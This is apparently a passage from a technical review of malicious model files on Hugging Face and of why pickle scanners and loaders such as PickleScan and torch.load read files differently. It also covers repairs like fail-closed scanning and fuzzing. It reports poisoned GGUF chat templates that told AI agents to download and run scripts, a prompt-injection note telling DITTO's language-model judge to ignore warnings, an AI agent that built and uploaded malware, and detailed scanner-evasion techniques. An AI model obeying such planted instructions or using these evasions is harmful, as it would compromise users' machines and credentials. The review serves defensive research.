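Several of the larger cases in 2026 did not involve reading pickles. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open OSS privacy filter* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads, until the company removed it in May. The malware came from a Python script, `loader.py`, that users ran themselves on Windows. In *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, Satou (2026) found that another attacker used the site purely as storage, with malware in a JavaScript package keeping stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

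JFrog's report of 24 November 2026 describes an attacker who used pickle and then stopped using it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent directed by someone JFrog couldn't identify built and uploaded a fake Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that would steal passwords and access keys if the victim loaded the model with `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets a model repository run its own code. As a backup, two pickle files contained the same payload, but PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 would have blocked them.

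About five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The model contained no pickle for a scanner to misread. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The only machine known to have leaked secrets was the agent's own, which ran the payload 14 seconds after the first upload.

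Two days after JFrog's report, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün notes that fewer people may have been affected, since Hugging Face counts downloads, not users. Hugging Face later disabled all five models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

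All five models were in GGUF, a pickle-free format for running language models on one's own computer. The attackers altered the chat template, a small program inside the file that prepares each conversation for the model. In three models, the template inserted hidden instructions telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows trojan stored after the model's weights, and their templates made the model begin its answers with a command for the user to run. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading the files did no harm by itself. The user had to paste the command into a terminal, or the agent needed permission to run the script.

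Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not detect the trojan, but it does not count as unexamined content under the definition in the first section, because the programs that load GGUF files also ignore everything after the weights. The command that the user pasted read the hidden bytes. A scanner that read GGUF exactly as the loader does would therefore still have missed the trojan.

The Malspark scan was large, but the five malicious models it found can't be taken as the total for Hugging Face. The published method covers chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files, with 572,184 templates parsed, and includes little about pickles.

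### How much the small number of known cases proves

Two possible cases of scanner evasion have been discovered in two years, but there may have been more, because people are unlikely to notice a file that the scanner has misread. Two discoveries suggest about four uploads if half of such files are discovered, or about 200 if one in 100 is. There is no good estimate of the actual discovery rate.

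The hand inspection by Qin and colleagues is more informative because it didn't depend on a scanner flagging files first. If their 685 files had been a random sample of unscanned pickles in popular repositories, finding no malicious ones would make a true rate above about 0.4% unlikely, using the usual 95% limit of three divided by the sample size. The real limit is higher, since many of the files probably came from the same repositories and resemble one another. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that hidden payloads are not widespread among popular models without a scan result.

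The cases from 2026 also suggest that attackers might seldom use parser differentials because simpler methods work. To use a differential, an attacker has to know how a particular scanner fails and hope that the victim loads the file with the right library and settings. A fake OpenAI model with a copied description and a Python script got more than 200,000 downloads. This reasoning applies best to attackers who want as many victims as possible on a public site. A file that the scanner misreads would be far more useful against a company that scans every model, forbids `trust_remote_code` and blocks whatever its scanner flags, and such an attack might never appear in a public report.

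## Why do scanners and loaders keep disagreeing?

PickleScan had 20 releases between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, according to piwheels. Some only extended the list of dangerous imports, but at least five fixed a case where PickleScan read files differently from the program that would load them. Researchers still kept finding new disagreements, including one in a zip reader that was less than four months old.

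### How PickleScan's zip reader changed

Trevor Madge of Sonatype found the mismatched member name and the altered flag bits, the two zip defects that PickleScan fixed in March 2025. The PickleScan release notes kept by Safety CLI link both fixes to a single commit, released in version 0.0.23 on 9 March. According to Miggo, that commit introduced RelaxedZipFile.

In Sonatype's advisory on the mismatched name, Madge had recommended that PickleScan use a more tolerant zip parser and, for malformed archives, log a warning and still try to extract the valid files. RelaxedZipFile was the tolerant parser. But according to OSV, PickleScan was still abandoning malformed archives entirely in June, when JFrog reported the CRC defect.

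PickleScan 0.0.24 came out on the same day as 0.0.23, and its one listed change was to "degrade gracefully" on password-protected archives. The new reader may have made this necessary, because a reader that ignores the encryption flag will read a member that really is encrypted as ordinary data, and will usually get nonsense. The release notes don't give the reason, so this is a guess.

GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record for the CRC defect, links to the vulnerable line of code in `relaxed_zipfile.py`, the file that defines the new reader. The record lists every version up to 0.0.30 as affected, including those from before the March repair, so the repair did not introduce the defect. RelaxedZipFile replaced zipfile's code for opening a member, but according to Miggo it still returned a standard zipfile object to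 read the contents. That object compares the CRCs, so the new reader kept the old check.

PickleScan's September repair sets one attribute of the zipfile object, `_expected_crc`, to `None`. By Python convention, the leading underscore marks an internal detail that may change without notice. If a later version of Python renamed the attribute, PickleScan's assignment would still succeed but would have no effect, and archives with wrong CRCs would stop the scan again. A regression test with a damaged archive would catch this.

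The table shows these repairs beside PickleScan's other repairs to how it reads files.

| Version | Released | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.22 | March 2025 | Finds pickles with unexpected extensions inside an archive |
| 0.0.23 | March 2025 | Tolerates mismatched names and altered flags in zip archives |
| 0.0.27 | August 2025 | Finds arguments to STACK_GLOBAL at the start of the stream |
| 0.0.31 | September 2025 | Ignores wrong CRCs, and tries other formats after a failed PyTorch scan |
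| 1.0.3 | February 2026 | Handles a magic number that the pickle computes |

Slow maintenance doesn't explain this history. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* thanks the maintainer for promptly fixing the four defects Madge found. JFrog also praised the quick response to its three reports, which took about nine weeks.

### Repairing one disagreement at a time

Each of these repairs was correct and improved PickleScan, but the March repair fixed only the two symptoms in the advisories. Anyone could have found the CRC defect by then, because PyTorch's code for skipping the check had been public since 2020.

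Liu and colleagues stopped the new reader by triggering six other zipfile errors. The September repair can have removed at most one of these, the wrong-length error, because the other five occur before zipfile reads a member.

The number of disagreements left after a repair depends on how many checks zipfile makes that PyTorch omits. People report these missing checks as they happen to find them, so a maintainer who only responds to reports can't tell how many remain. A maintainer could instead go through zipfile's checks systematically, as Liu and colleagues did from an attacker's perspective.

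Removing checks is also risky. When a strict scanner finds contradictory records, it stops with an error that somebody may notice. Without the checks, it continues, and unless it resolves the contradiction the way PyTorch does, it scans the wrong bytes and reports the file as clean.

The public databases make the pattern harder to see. Sonatype classifies the mismatched-name defect as "Improperly Implemented Security Check for Standard", while GitLab classifies it as "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity". The CRC record has the label "Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions". All three labels describe a fault within one program, but PickleScan's behaviour was a fault only because PyTorch's was different. A search of these databases by weakness type would not find the two zip defects together.

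### Separate code for the same format

A scanner and a loader that ran the same code on a file would read it the same way. Two earlier cases offer indirect evidence for this. The user who found that ModelScan and PyTorch could read different copies of `data.pkl` reported no such problem for `.keras` and `.npz` files, whose loaders use the same zip module as ModelScan. PickleScan and ModelScan, which share code, had the same bug in handling STACK_GLOBAL.

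Scanners and loaders might disagree even if PyTorch's developers wrote both, since Android had the same problem within a single operating system. Android checked the signature of an app package, which is a zip archive, with a Java program and then extracted the package with a C++ program (Virus Bulletin, 2015). Attackers could use differences between the two programs to install an altered app without breaking its signature.

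Scanner developers have a good reason to write their own pickle parser, since calling `torch.load` on a suspicious file could run the payload. Extracting a file from a zip archive executes nothing, so convenience is a more likely reason for not using PyTorch's zip reader. That reader comes with PyTorch, a very large package, whereas piwheels lists no dependencies for PickleScan, so people can install it on its own.

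Scanners and loaders can disagree because they parse files with separate code, but that doesn't determine where they disagree. The table lists five further explanations, each with a case that fits it and a case that doesn't.

| Explanation | Case that fits | Case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The format has no specification | Python's own pickle implementations disagree with one another | Zip has a specification |
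| The loader tolerates irregular files | Wrong CRCs and mismatched names | Compressed Joblib files, which are perfectly regular |
| The loader supports obsolete formats | PyTorch's tar archives and stacked pickles | The zip defects, which affect PyTorch's current format |
| Many loaders share an extension | Pickles named `.skops` | The CRC defect, which involves only `torch.load` |
| The scanner stops at the first error | Broken pickle streams | Two copies of `data.pkl`, which cause no error |

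None of the five explanations covers every defect, and most real defects take two or three of them to explain. The CRC defect, for example, required both a tolerant loader and a scanner that stopped after an error.

### Specifications and tolerant loaders

The lack of a precise specification doesn't explain every disagreement. Python's *zipfile* documentation cites the PKZIP Application Note for the definition of the zip format. You et al. are right that this document is imprecise, and the imprecision may well account for some of the differences they found among 50 parsers. It can't account for the CRC defect, in which *zipfile* enforces the CRC field and PyTorch ignores it, because nobody disputes what the field means.

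A scanner could therefore follow a perfect specification and still miss a payload. A better specification would help only if `torch.load` also rejected every file that violated it. Until then, a scanner has to match the behavior set by the loader's source code and build options, both of which can change between releases.

PyTorch's developers had a sensible reason to leave the CRC check off, because enforcing it would block some legitimate files, such as the Jina embedding model. The check would do little for security by itself, since an attacker can easily compute the correct value for a malicious file. Turning it back on would help mainly by making PyTorch agree with other people's scanners, but PyTorch's developers would get the complaints from users whose files stopped loading.

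### Old formats and many loaders

Obsolete formats also cause disagreements. PyTorch's developers already have working code for the tar format, and keeping it takes little work. Someone writing a new scanner has to discover that the format exists, learn its layout from the loader's source and write a parser for files that hardly anyone has made in years. Liu and colleagues add that pickle, NumPy and Joblib were general-purpose tools before people used them to store models. Machine-learning libraries that adopted them now have to support whatever those tools can read, including compression options that nobody designed with model scanners in mind.

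Qin and colleagues ran into the problem of multiple loaders while building their scanner, DITTO. By default it picks a loading function from the file's extension, and they warn that this can select the wrong loader or overlook an uncommon extension such as `.model`. They let the user specify the loader instead, which is reasonable for someone about to load the file. But Hugging Face scans files when they are uploaded, and can't ask future downloaders which loader they will use.

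Stopping at an error determines how much damage a disagreement does, but it doesn't cause the disagreement. Most software should stop when it can't parse its input, since guessing could corrupt data. Scanner developers probably brought this habit to their scanners, along with libraries such as zipfile that also stop at errors.

### Replies from Keras, TorchServe and NVIDIA

An alternative to improving the scanners is to simplify the loaders. Liu and colleagues reported some of their 22 loading paths to the libraries' maintainers. Keras's developers closed the path from a `.keras` file through NumPy to a pickle. TorchServe's developers said the path in their library was a feature. NVIDIA fixed NeMo's Joblib path but not the one through `torch.load`.

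These replies differ largely because some repairs would have broken many more legitimate files than others. Keras used NumPy to load weights, which are ordinary arrays of numbers, and NumPy has a restricted mode that loads such arrays without pickle. Closing the pickle path probably affected almost no legitimate files. NeMo's Joblib path was similarly narrow because it served one type of speech model.

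TorchServe's developers could have restricted what a PyTorch file inside a package may contain, but they could hardly have refused such files. From their point of view, a scanner that can't look inside the package is incomplete.

NVIDIA accepted the `torch.load` issue as valid and, with management approval, entered it in a risk register for review after one year. Liu and colleagues published this in August 2025, so the review should have been due by August 2026 at the latest. Qin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe NeMo archives as containing a pickle-based checkpoint that NeMo loads.

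NeMo also shows how one library can undo a security fix made in another. PyTorch 2.6 turned weights_only on by default, but according to Liu and colleagues, NeMo explicitly turns it off to keep its own models usable. NVIDIA's customers presumably have many such models. An update that stopped those models from loading would certainly harm customers, while the attack it was meant to prevent might never come. That harm is a real drawback, even if one thinks NVIDIA should have moved faster.

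Liu and colleagues conclude from the replies that maintainers can't simply patch the problem away, and that users need third-party scanners. The replies support that conclusion, and they also imply that scanner developers have to keep up with loading paths maintained by other people, who have good reasons to keep those paths and no obligation to announce changes.

### The same problem in network monitors and antivirus programs

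Security researchers described this kind of failure long before anyone shared model files. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and try to work out what it will do to the computers that receive it. The paper identifies two basic weaknesses in these systems. The traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to tell what is happening on the receiving machines, and a passive monitor is inherently "fail-open", because traffic continues to flow if an attacker disables the monitor.

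Both weaknesses have counterparts in model scanning, but they are easier to avoid there. A scanner has the entire file and can take as long as needed to examine it, and its developers can read the source code of any open-source loader. They may not know which loader will open the file, but they can have the scanner check it against several. A scanner also doesn't have to fail open, because a hub or a company can hold a file back until the scan is complete, which a passive network monitor can't do with traffic.

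Antivirus programs are a closer parallel. Jana and Shmatikov's 2012 paper, *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, called file processing the weakest link in malware defence and described two classes of attack. A chameleon attack misleads the detector about the file's type, as the renamed `model.bin` did to PickleScan. In a werewolf attack, the detector identifies the type correctly but parses the file differently from the application that opens it, as with the two copies of `data.pkl`. Neither attack alters the malicious code, so even a simple, well-known virus could get through. Liu and colleagues got the same result 13 years later with a plain call to `os.system`.

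Better file identification has not ended chameleon attacks. Magika, Google's open-source file identifier, uses machine learning instead of the fixed rules older tools use, and a malware scanner can use its output to choose a specialised detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing a handful of bytes could make Magika misidentify common file types, such as Word documents and PDFs, so that they went to the wrong detector. The attack also worked on Google's production classifier.

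The developers of model scanners could have anticipated the general problem from the published warnings, but the specific defects were harder to foresee. They depended on details of `torch.load` and Joblib that were outside the scope of earlier papers.

### Does undecidability explain the disagreements?

Language-theoretic security, the school of research that includes *The Seven Turrets of Babel* by Momot and colleagues, offers a deeper explanation. It treats an input format as a formal language and a parser as a program that recognises that language. Its argument relies on a theorem about context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. Whether two such grammars describe the same language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every pair. For simpler classes of language, such as the regular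 languages, an algorithm exists. Researchers in this school therefore advise designers to keep formats simple, so that people can check whether two parsers agree.

The theorem is correct and the advice is sound, but the defects in model scanners have simpler causes. Undecidability means that no procedure works for every pair of grammars, but people can still find the differences between two particular programs, or even prove that the two agree. PickleScan compared two names that PyTorch didn't compare, began a search one position too late, and trusted a file extension. A programmer could have found any of these defects in an afternoon by reading the source code of both programs, and researchers found several by changing a few bytes and running both.

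The pickle format is also easier to analyze than its reputation suggests. It has no loops or branches, so a scanner can follow the stream in a single pass.

The theoretical limit does apply once a pickle calls a Python function, because the function can be any program and no scanner can predict what every program will return. A scanner therefore can't always determine what value the loader will get for the magic number that a pickle computes, or for a new extension registry entry that depends on such a call.

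Even here, a scanner doesn't have to match the loader exactly to be safe, because it can flag anything it can't resolve, including a computed magic number. This causes false alarms on harmless files that do something unusual. How many depends on how people write model files, which the theorem doesn't address.

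## How can a scanner read a file as the loader does?

A scanner can be safe without understanding every file, as long as nobody treats a file it couldn't read as clean. Any company can adopt that rule without waiting for the scanner's maintainers. The rule doesn't help with files that the scanner misreads without an error, so maintainers and researchers have also tried rejecting internally inconsistent archives, unpacking files with the loader's own code, and generating many odd files to find disagreements before attackers do.

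### Blocking files that the scanner couldn't read

A system that fails closed needs a third result, "unchecked", besides "dangerous" and "clean". It covers crashes, timeouts, unsupported formats, skipped archive members and scans that never finish. Cisco's *Breaking the Jar* describes two irregular pickles that company researchers uploaded to Hugging Face. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, flagged both as suspicious, but other scanners on the site stayed at "Queued" indefinitely. A download script that rejects a model only when a scanner reports a problem will let through files stuck at "Queued" unless it treats that status as unchecked.

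Lan and colleagues at eBay had to separate these outcomes to compare ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling. A scanner can return an error code and still print a valid detection, so they wrote an adapter for each scanner that read the printed output as well as the exit code. They sorted every result into one of six categories: a security finding, a clean result, an unsupported format, an incomplete scan, a scanner error, or a remark unrelated to the security question. A fail-closed policy would admit a file only if the result was clean.

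Their collection had 170 files in 145 families, with a file and its renamed copies in the same family. They built 70 families to be malicious and 65 to be benign, and left 10 families of malformed pickles unlabelled. These are the results for the 135 labelled families.

| Outcome | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious, no verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
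| Benign, cleared | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Benign, flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Benign, no verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan gave a verdict for only 67 of the 135 families (49.6%), though all of those verdicts were correct. A company that blocked only what ModelScan flagged would let through 48 of the 70 malicious families. If it also blocked files whose scans didn't finish, it would stop all 70, but it would also block 20 of the 65 benign families (31%).

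A company could instead pass the files that ModelScan didn't finish scanning to a second scanner, such as ModelAudit. ModelAudit flagged all 48 malicious families among these files, but also all 20 benign ones, so this would have blocked the same labelled files as blocking every unfinished file outright. The second scan could still help a human reviewer, since a report that names an import is more useful than an error message.

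Lan and colleagues traced all the false alarms to custom objects in the benign files. Rebuilding these objects requires the same kinds of operations as an attack. A company that wants to ban those operations altogether might not consider the warnings mistakes.

All the files were synthetic, and the researchers chose the mix to expose differences between scanners, so 31% isn't a forecast. In the benchmark that Qin and colleagues assembled mostly from real models, rejecting every model whose scan doesn't finish would block 22% of the harmless ones with ModelScan and about 1% with PickleScan, on top of those each scanner wrongly flags. How much failing closed disrupts a company depends mainly on how often the scanner fails on ordinary files. The company can measure that on the models it already uses before it turns the policy on.

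Lan and colleagues renamed files from five malicious pickle families, giving them extensions such as `.txt`, `.py` and `.bin`, or none, and no verdict from the three scanners changed. The test didn't include PickleScan, which JFrog had defeated by changing a file's extension. It also left each file's bytes unchanged, so it doesn't show how the scanners handle altered archives or streams.

JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails. They could often hold the file instead of deleting it, since a harmless model, such as the Jina embedding model, may scan successfully with a newer version of the scanner. If a policy blocks too many harmless files, people will look for ways around it. JFrog makes this argument against strict allowlists, which it says encourage developers to bypass or disable security controls. The same argument applies to a scanner that fails on a fifth of harmless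 models.

### Refusing archives that contradict themselves

When two records in an archive conflict, a scanner can try to predict which one the loader will use, or it can refuse the file. Refusing doesn't require identifying the recipient's loader. If all the records in an archive are consistent, there are far fewer ways for two parsers to extract different contents from it.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python installers download packages, adopted this approach after the discovery of the two differentials in uv. Many of its packages are wheels, which are zip archives. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) lists the archives that the site now refuses:

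- archives with invalid records or framing
- archives in which a filename appears twice
- archives whose local headers and central directory list different files
- archives with data after the end, or with more than one end record
- archives with a wrong value in the record that locates the ZIP64 end record

PyPI makes these checks when someone uploads a package, so everyone who downloads from the site benefits, whichever installer or version they use. A model hub could do the same for checkpoints.

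PyPI also measured how many popular packages would fail its checks. Of the 15,000 most downloaded packages, 13,468 publish wheels, and 13,460 of those had no problems. Four of the other eight left a file out of RECORD, a list inside each wheel of the files it should contain. Two had a mismatch between RECORD and the zip headers, and two had duplicate filenames. PyPI refused ambiguous zip structures from the start, but gave developers six months of warning emails before it would reject wheels that didn't match their RECORD file.

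Astral added similar checks to uv. To save time, uv reads an archive from front to back as it downloads, so it reads the local headers before the central directory. It now compares the two when the directory arrives and rejects the archive if either has an entry that the other lacks. It also reads to the end of the file to make sure that no second archive follows. Astral found zip errors in three of the top 15,000 packages, all apparently benign, and uv still accepts errors of that kind. Users whose packages stop installing can turn off the new checks with a setting that has "insecure" in its name.

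These checks still missed an ambiguity. GitLab lists a later uv advisory about archive members with null bytes in their names, which different installers extracted differently. Comparing the local header with the directory won't reveal this problem, because both can contain the same name and parsers can still read it differently. A list of forbidden features has to grow as people discover new ambiguities, much like a denylist of dangerous functions.

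Applied to model files, PyPI's rules would catch the mismatched member names that got past PickleScan and the repeated `data.pkl` that got past ModelScan. They would not flag a compressed Joblib file or stacked pickles, because neither contains a contradiction.

Among legitimate files, those with wrong CRCs are most at risk of being refused. uv now rejects archives with incorrect CRCs, and a model scanner with the same rule would refuse the Jina model. But a wrong CRC doesn't make it ambiguous which bytes to scan. PickleScan and PyTorch identified the same bytes as `data.pkl` and differed only in whether they accepted them. A scanner can read those bytes, note the wrong CRC and continue. If two members have the same name, however, the scanner has to choose between them. It would therefore make sense for a model scanner to refuse a file only when it contains contradictions about which bytes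 belong to which member.

Rules written for packages also need adjusting. PyTorch checkpoints have both a ZIP64 end record and an ordinary one, so a rule that rejects any file with more than one end record could reject them all. A scanner has to distinguish the two kinds and allow one of each.

Nobody appears to have published a count like PyPI's for model files. A hub could make one fairly easily, since it can read the zip records without unpickling anything. Contradictions other than wrong CRCs are probably rare, because most checkpoints come from one function, `torch.save`, but this is a guess.

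Pickle streams contain fewer redundant fields than zip archives. One is the length in a FRAME opcode, which gives the number of bytes in the next block. Applegate and Kellas found that Python's own pickle implementations differ in how they handle frames whose lengths don't fit the stream, and Python's developers have left these differences in place. A scanner could refuse streams with irregular frames and reject few legitimate files, because Python doesn't write such frames.

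### Unpacking the file with the loader's own code

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, avoids guessing how a library will unpack a file by having the library do it. The scan goes through six steps:

1. DITTO chooses one of six loading functions, such as `torch.load` or `joblib.load`. The file's extension decides which, unless the user names one.
2. DITTO calls that function on the file. The library's own code recognises the format, opens any archives and decompresses the contents, exactly as in a normal load.
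3. When the library passes a pickle stream to the unpickler, DITTO intercepts the call and takes the stream.
4. DITTO runs the stream in its own imitation of the unpickler. It carries out routine opcodes, such as those that push text or build a list. When an opcode would import, call or change an object outside a list of safe ones, DITTO creates a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs.
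5. DITTO works backwards from the risky operations and discards every part of the record that didn't contribute to them.
6. A language model reads the remaining record and judges whether the operations are rebuilding a model or attacking the user.

One malicious model in the study produced a record of 258 states, each the result of one operation. DITTO kept the two that showed Python's `eval` function being imported and then called on text written by the attacker. Because `eval` runs text as code, the language model classified the file as likely malicious.

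The judgement in the last step depends on how the file uses a function. The file for YOLO11, a harmless image-recognition model, imports `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name and is useful to attackers. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the file. DITTO's record showed that the file used `getattr` to fetch an ordinary method of the network's detection module, and the language model cleared it.

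Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 1,051 models. It finished scanning all of them, including the seven tar and Joblib files for which the other scanners returned no result. It flagged all 92 malicious models and, on average over three runs, seven of the 959 harmless ones (0.7%). PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it finished scanning. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per model, about 20 times as long as PickleScan, but 4.0 of those seconds were spent running the language model.

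The researchers then changed the language model and kept everything else the same.

| Language model | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (default) | 7 | 0 | 4.2 s |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 1.5 s |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.1 s |

DITTO finished all 1,051 scans with each of the three language models, so the choice of model affected only the verdicts. The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano cleared were demonstrations that ran a command to print a message or did something equally mild. A scanner should flag such files because they could run any other command, though a language model might understandably call them harmless. DITTO's result of no missed attacks therefore depends on using a suitable language model. The evidence that DITTO can read files that other scanners can't is stronger, because that result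 was the same with all three models.

The 20 false alarms that DITTO raised over the three runs also came from the last step. In seven, the language model's reasoning described a harmless file, but its verdict contradicted that. In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information for the model to rule out an attack.

An attacker can also write text for the language model to read. In one preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid a payload among more than 800 harmless states and included a note telling the reader to ignore all warnings. DITTO still identified the attack. One test is little evidence that DITTO would withstand an attacker who can try many notes, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

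### Where DITTO can still differ from the loader

DITTO unpacks a file correctly only if it uses the same loading function as the recipient, and the file extension doesn't always identify that function. By default, DITTO sends `.pkl` files to `torch.load`, but people also save scikit-learn models as `.pkl` files and load them with Joblib. A hub that doesn't know the recipient's loader could run DITTO's first five steps once for each plausible loader. Those steps took less than 0.2 seconds per file on average.

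DITTO's imitation of the unpickler may also introduce differences. DITTO uses the library's code for archives and compression, so it handles those as the library does. It imitates the unpickler because the real one would run the payload. Python's own developers have not kept their pickle implementations fully consistent, and there is no reason to think DITTO's imitation is free of such differences.

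DITTO's placeholders could also make a loader stop early. After DITTO intercepts a pickle, the library continues with a placeholder wherever the file would have called a risky function. With the stacked-pickle file whose magic number comes from a function call, `torch.load` would compare a placeholder with the real magic number, and would presumably stop before it reached the pickle with the payload. DITTO could still flag the file because it would have the function call on record. But the seven evasive files in the test didn't include this case, and it is a reason for caution about the researchers' guarantee that DITTO can scan every pickle in a file when it has the right loader.

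The method also runs the loader's parser on files that haven't yet been judged safe. Every scanner parses such files, but PickleScan does so largely in Python, while PyTorch's zip reader is written in C and C++. In those languages, a mistake in handling a malformed file can corrupt memory, and in the worst case an attacker can use it to run code without any pickle. Qin and colleagues assume that the library is trustworthy and uncompromised, but such a library can still have these bugs. The library also does whatever else it normally does while loading a file, such as writing temporary files. Anyone who scans this way should therefore use a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access and nothing worth stealing.

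### SafePickle and nine evasive files

A scanner can instead open the difficult containers with its own code. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) do this in *SafePickle*. They object to loaders advertised as safe for untrusted files, because such a loader still loads a file that may be harmful. SafePickle splits each pickle into opcodes with `pickletools`, calculates each opcode's share of the stream, and passes these shares to a classifier, which the researchers trained and tested on 727 files from Hugging Face. The classifier doesn't use the opcodes' arguments, so it doesn't need to work out what STACK_GLOBAL imports, which PickleScan and ModelScan failed to do.

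The researchers recreated nine evasive files from the loading paths published by Liu and colleagues: pickles inside a zip archive, a nested zip archive, a tar archive and six compression formats. SafePickle parsed and flagged all nine, while the other scanners in the comparison failed on most. It also flagged five real malicious files, including the four nullifAI files with broken streams.

If the nine files contain much the same pickle in different wrappers, they test the unpacking code nine times and the classifier only once. The most important part is therefore the unpacking code, which the paper says little about. For a related tool, Ohayon and colleagues reused PickleScan's code for finding pickles in a file, but that code alone can't explain the result, because PickleScan couldn't open the compressed files. The researchers describe their own code as proprietary and haven't released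 it, so nobody else can check how it handles the containers.

The classifier is less convincing. The version that did best on the researchers' own files cleared only 61% of the benign models in an outside collection. An attacker might also change the proportions by adding harmless opcodes, a possibility the researchers leave for future work.

### Four malicious files and three repairs

The following table shows the result of applying each repair separately to four malicious files from earlier sections. It assumes that the scanner still has the defect in question and that the victim calls `torch.load` with `weights_only` off. The last column assumes that DITTO also uses `torch.load`.

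| File | Block unread files | Refuse contradictory archives | Unpack with the loader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip archive with a wrong CRC | Stops it, because the scan ends in an error | Stops it only if the rule includes CRCs | Reaches the payload, because PyTorch ignores the CRC |
| Zip archive with two copies of `data.pkl` | Misses it, because the scanner reads the harmless copy without an error | Stops it, because a name appears twice | Reaches the payload, because PyTorch's reader picks the copy |
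| Pickle that breaks after the payload | Stops it, because the scan ends in an error | Misses it, because no two records disagree | Reaches the payload, but has to keep its record when the stream breaks |
| Plain pickle renamed `model.bin` | Stops it, because the PyTorch parser reports an error | Misses it, because nothing inside the file states its type | Reaches the payload, because `torch.load` unpickles whatever it can't identify |

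Blocking unread files and refusing contradictory archives would together stop all four. Neither requires PyTorch, a language model or a sandbox, so most organisations should probably start with this combination. It would still miss a file without contradictions that the scanner reads only in part, such as a series of stacked pickles when ModelScan stops after the first. DITTO should reach the later pickles, because `torch.load` reads each in turn.

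People use `.bin` for several formats, so although the name `model.bin` arguably contradicts the last file's contents, a rule based on the name would either allow that file or refuse many legitimate ones.

Blocking unread files or files with wrong CRCs can also reject harmless ones, such as the Jina model. DITTO's method would unpack that model normally, since PyTorch does. Using the loader's code takes the most computing resources of the three fixes, but it is the only one that doesn't refuse a file just for being irregular.

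### Searching for disagreements automatically

All of these repairs take effect when a file arrives, but a scanner's developers can also look for disagreements between parsers beforehand with a fuzzer, as You et al. did for zip. A pickle parser immediately rejects nearly all random bytes, so Cisco wrote pickle-fuzzer, which generates streams that follow the format's rules but contain combinations that no ordinary program would write.

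The fuzzer keeps its own copy of the unpickler's stack and memo (the store of numbered values). At each step it lists the valid opcodes, picks one at random, sometimes alters its argument, and updates the stack and memo. It repeats this until the pickle is long enough. Cisco AI Defense's *Pickle Fuzzer*, the tool's documentation, gives a default length of 60 to 300 opcodes and a speed of about 10,000 pickles per second on one processor core.

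Cisco first ran the fuzzer on its own commercial scanner and quickly found two faults, both of which could end a scan before the analysis was complete. It then found the same two in the open-source scanners:

- A stream could refer to a number in the memo under which nothing had been stored. The scanners looked it up without checking and crashed.
- A stream could put a bytearray, a changeable sequence of bytes, where a scanner expected text. Some scanners then tried to add it to a Python set, which accepts only values that can't change, and crashed.

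PickleScan's maintainers fixed the faults in version 0.0.32, and Fickling's maintainers fixed them in version 0.1.5. Cisco says two of the three teams it contacted were responsive. It lists no fixed version of ModelScan.

Both faults abort the scan, which is the kind of failure this method finds most easily. A tester who runs pickle-fuzzer against a scanner alone will notice crashes but not silent misreadings. The tool also generates only pickle streams, so it can't test how a scanner opens zip archives. By default it leaves out the EXT opcodes, which import objects by number, so a developer who kept the default settings would not have found the registry problem that Qin and colleagues demonstrated.

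Finding misreadings takes differential testing, which Applegate and Kellas applied to pickle with their tool PickleFuzzer. Two of the three Python implementations it compares execute what they read, so the researchers replaced the function that handles imports with one that always returns a harmless stand-in. This let them run millions of generated pickles containing import opcodes without executing anything dangerous.

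The main test ran for a week but found all 13 of its disagreements in the first six minutes. A 12-hour test with much larger inputs found one more. Four of the 14 could hide a payload from scanners that rely on `pickletools`. In one, the loading implementations accepted integers in base 16, while `pickletools` expected base 10 and raised an error. PickleScan then gave no warning about a pickle that ran operating-system commands. Python's developers have fixed that disagreement and two of the other three. The fixes are in Python's standard library, so they help every scanner that uses `pickletools`, but only if it runs on a new enough version of Python.

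Applegate and Kellas also asked a researcher who hadn't seen the fuzzer's results to compare the three implementations by hand. After about 60 hours, far longer than the fuzzer took, the researcher had also found 14 disagreements, 10 of them the same as the fuzzer's. One of the four that the fuzzer missed could help an attacker get past a scanner. It involved a piece of text with a stated length of more than two gigabytes, a value that random tests seldom produce. The fuzzer is also designed to generate only well-formed pickles, so it would not have found the broken streams in the nullifAI files.

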